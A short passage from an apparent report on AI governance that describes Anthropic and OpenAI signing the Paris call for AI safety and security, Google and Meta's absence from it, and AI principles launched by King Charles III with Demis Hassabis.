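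In November Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody has settled how to enforce the call.

Hassabis was the most prominent technologist behind a set of AI principles that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the principles, developers should accept "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but the principles aren't meant to shape regulation. Google's absence from the Paris call is little evidence about Hassabis himself, since he doesn't control the company.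 The principles are an easier promise for Google than the Paris call because they contain no deadline and no test that it could fail.
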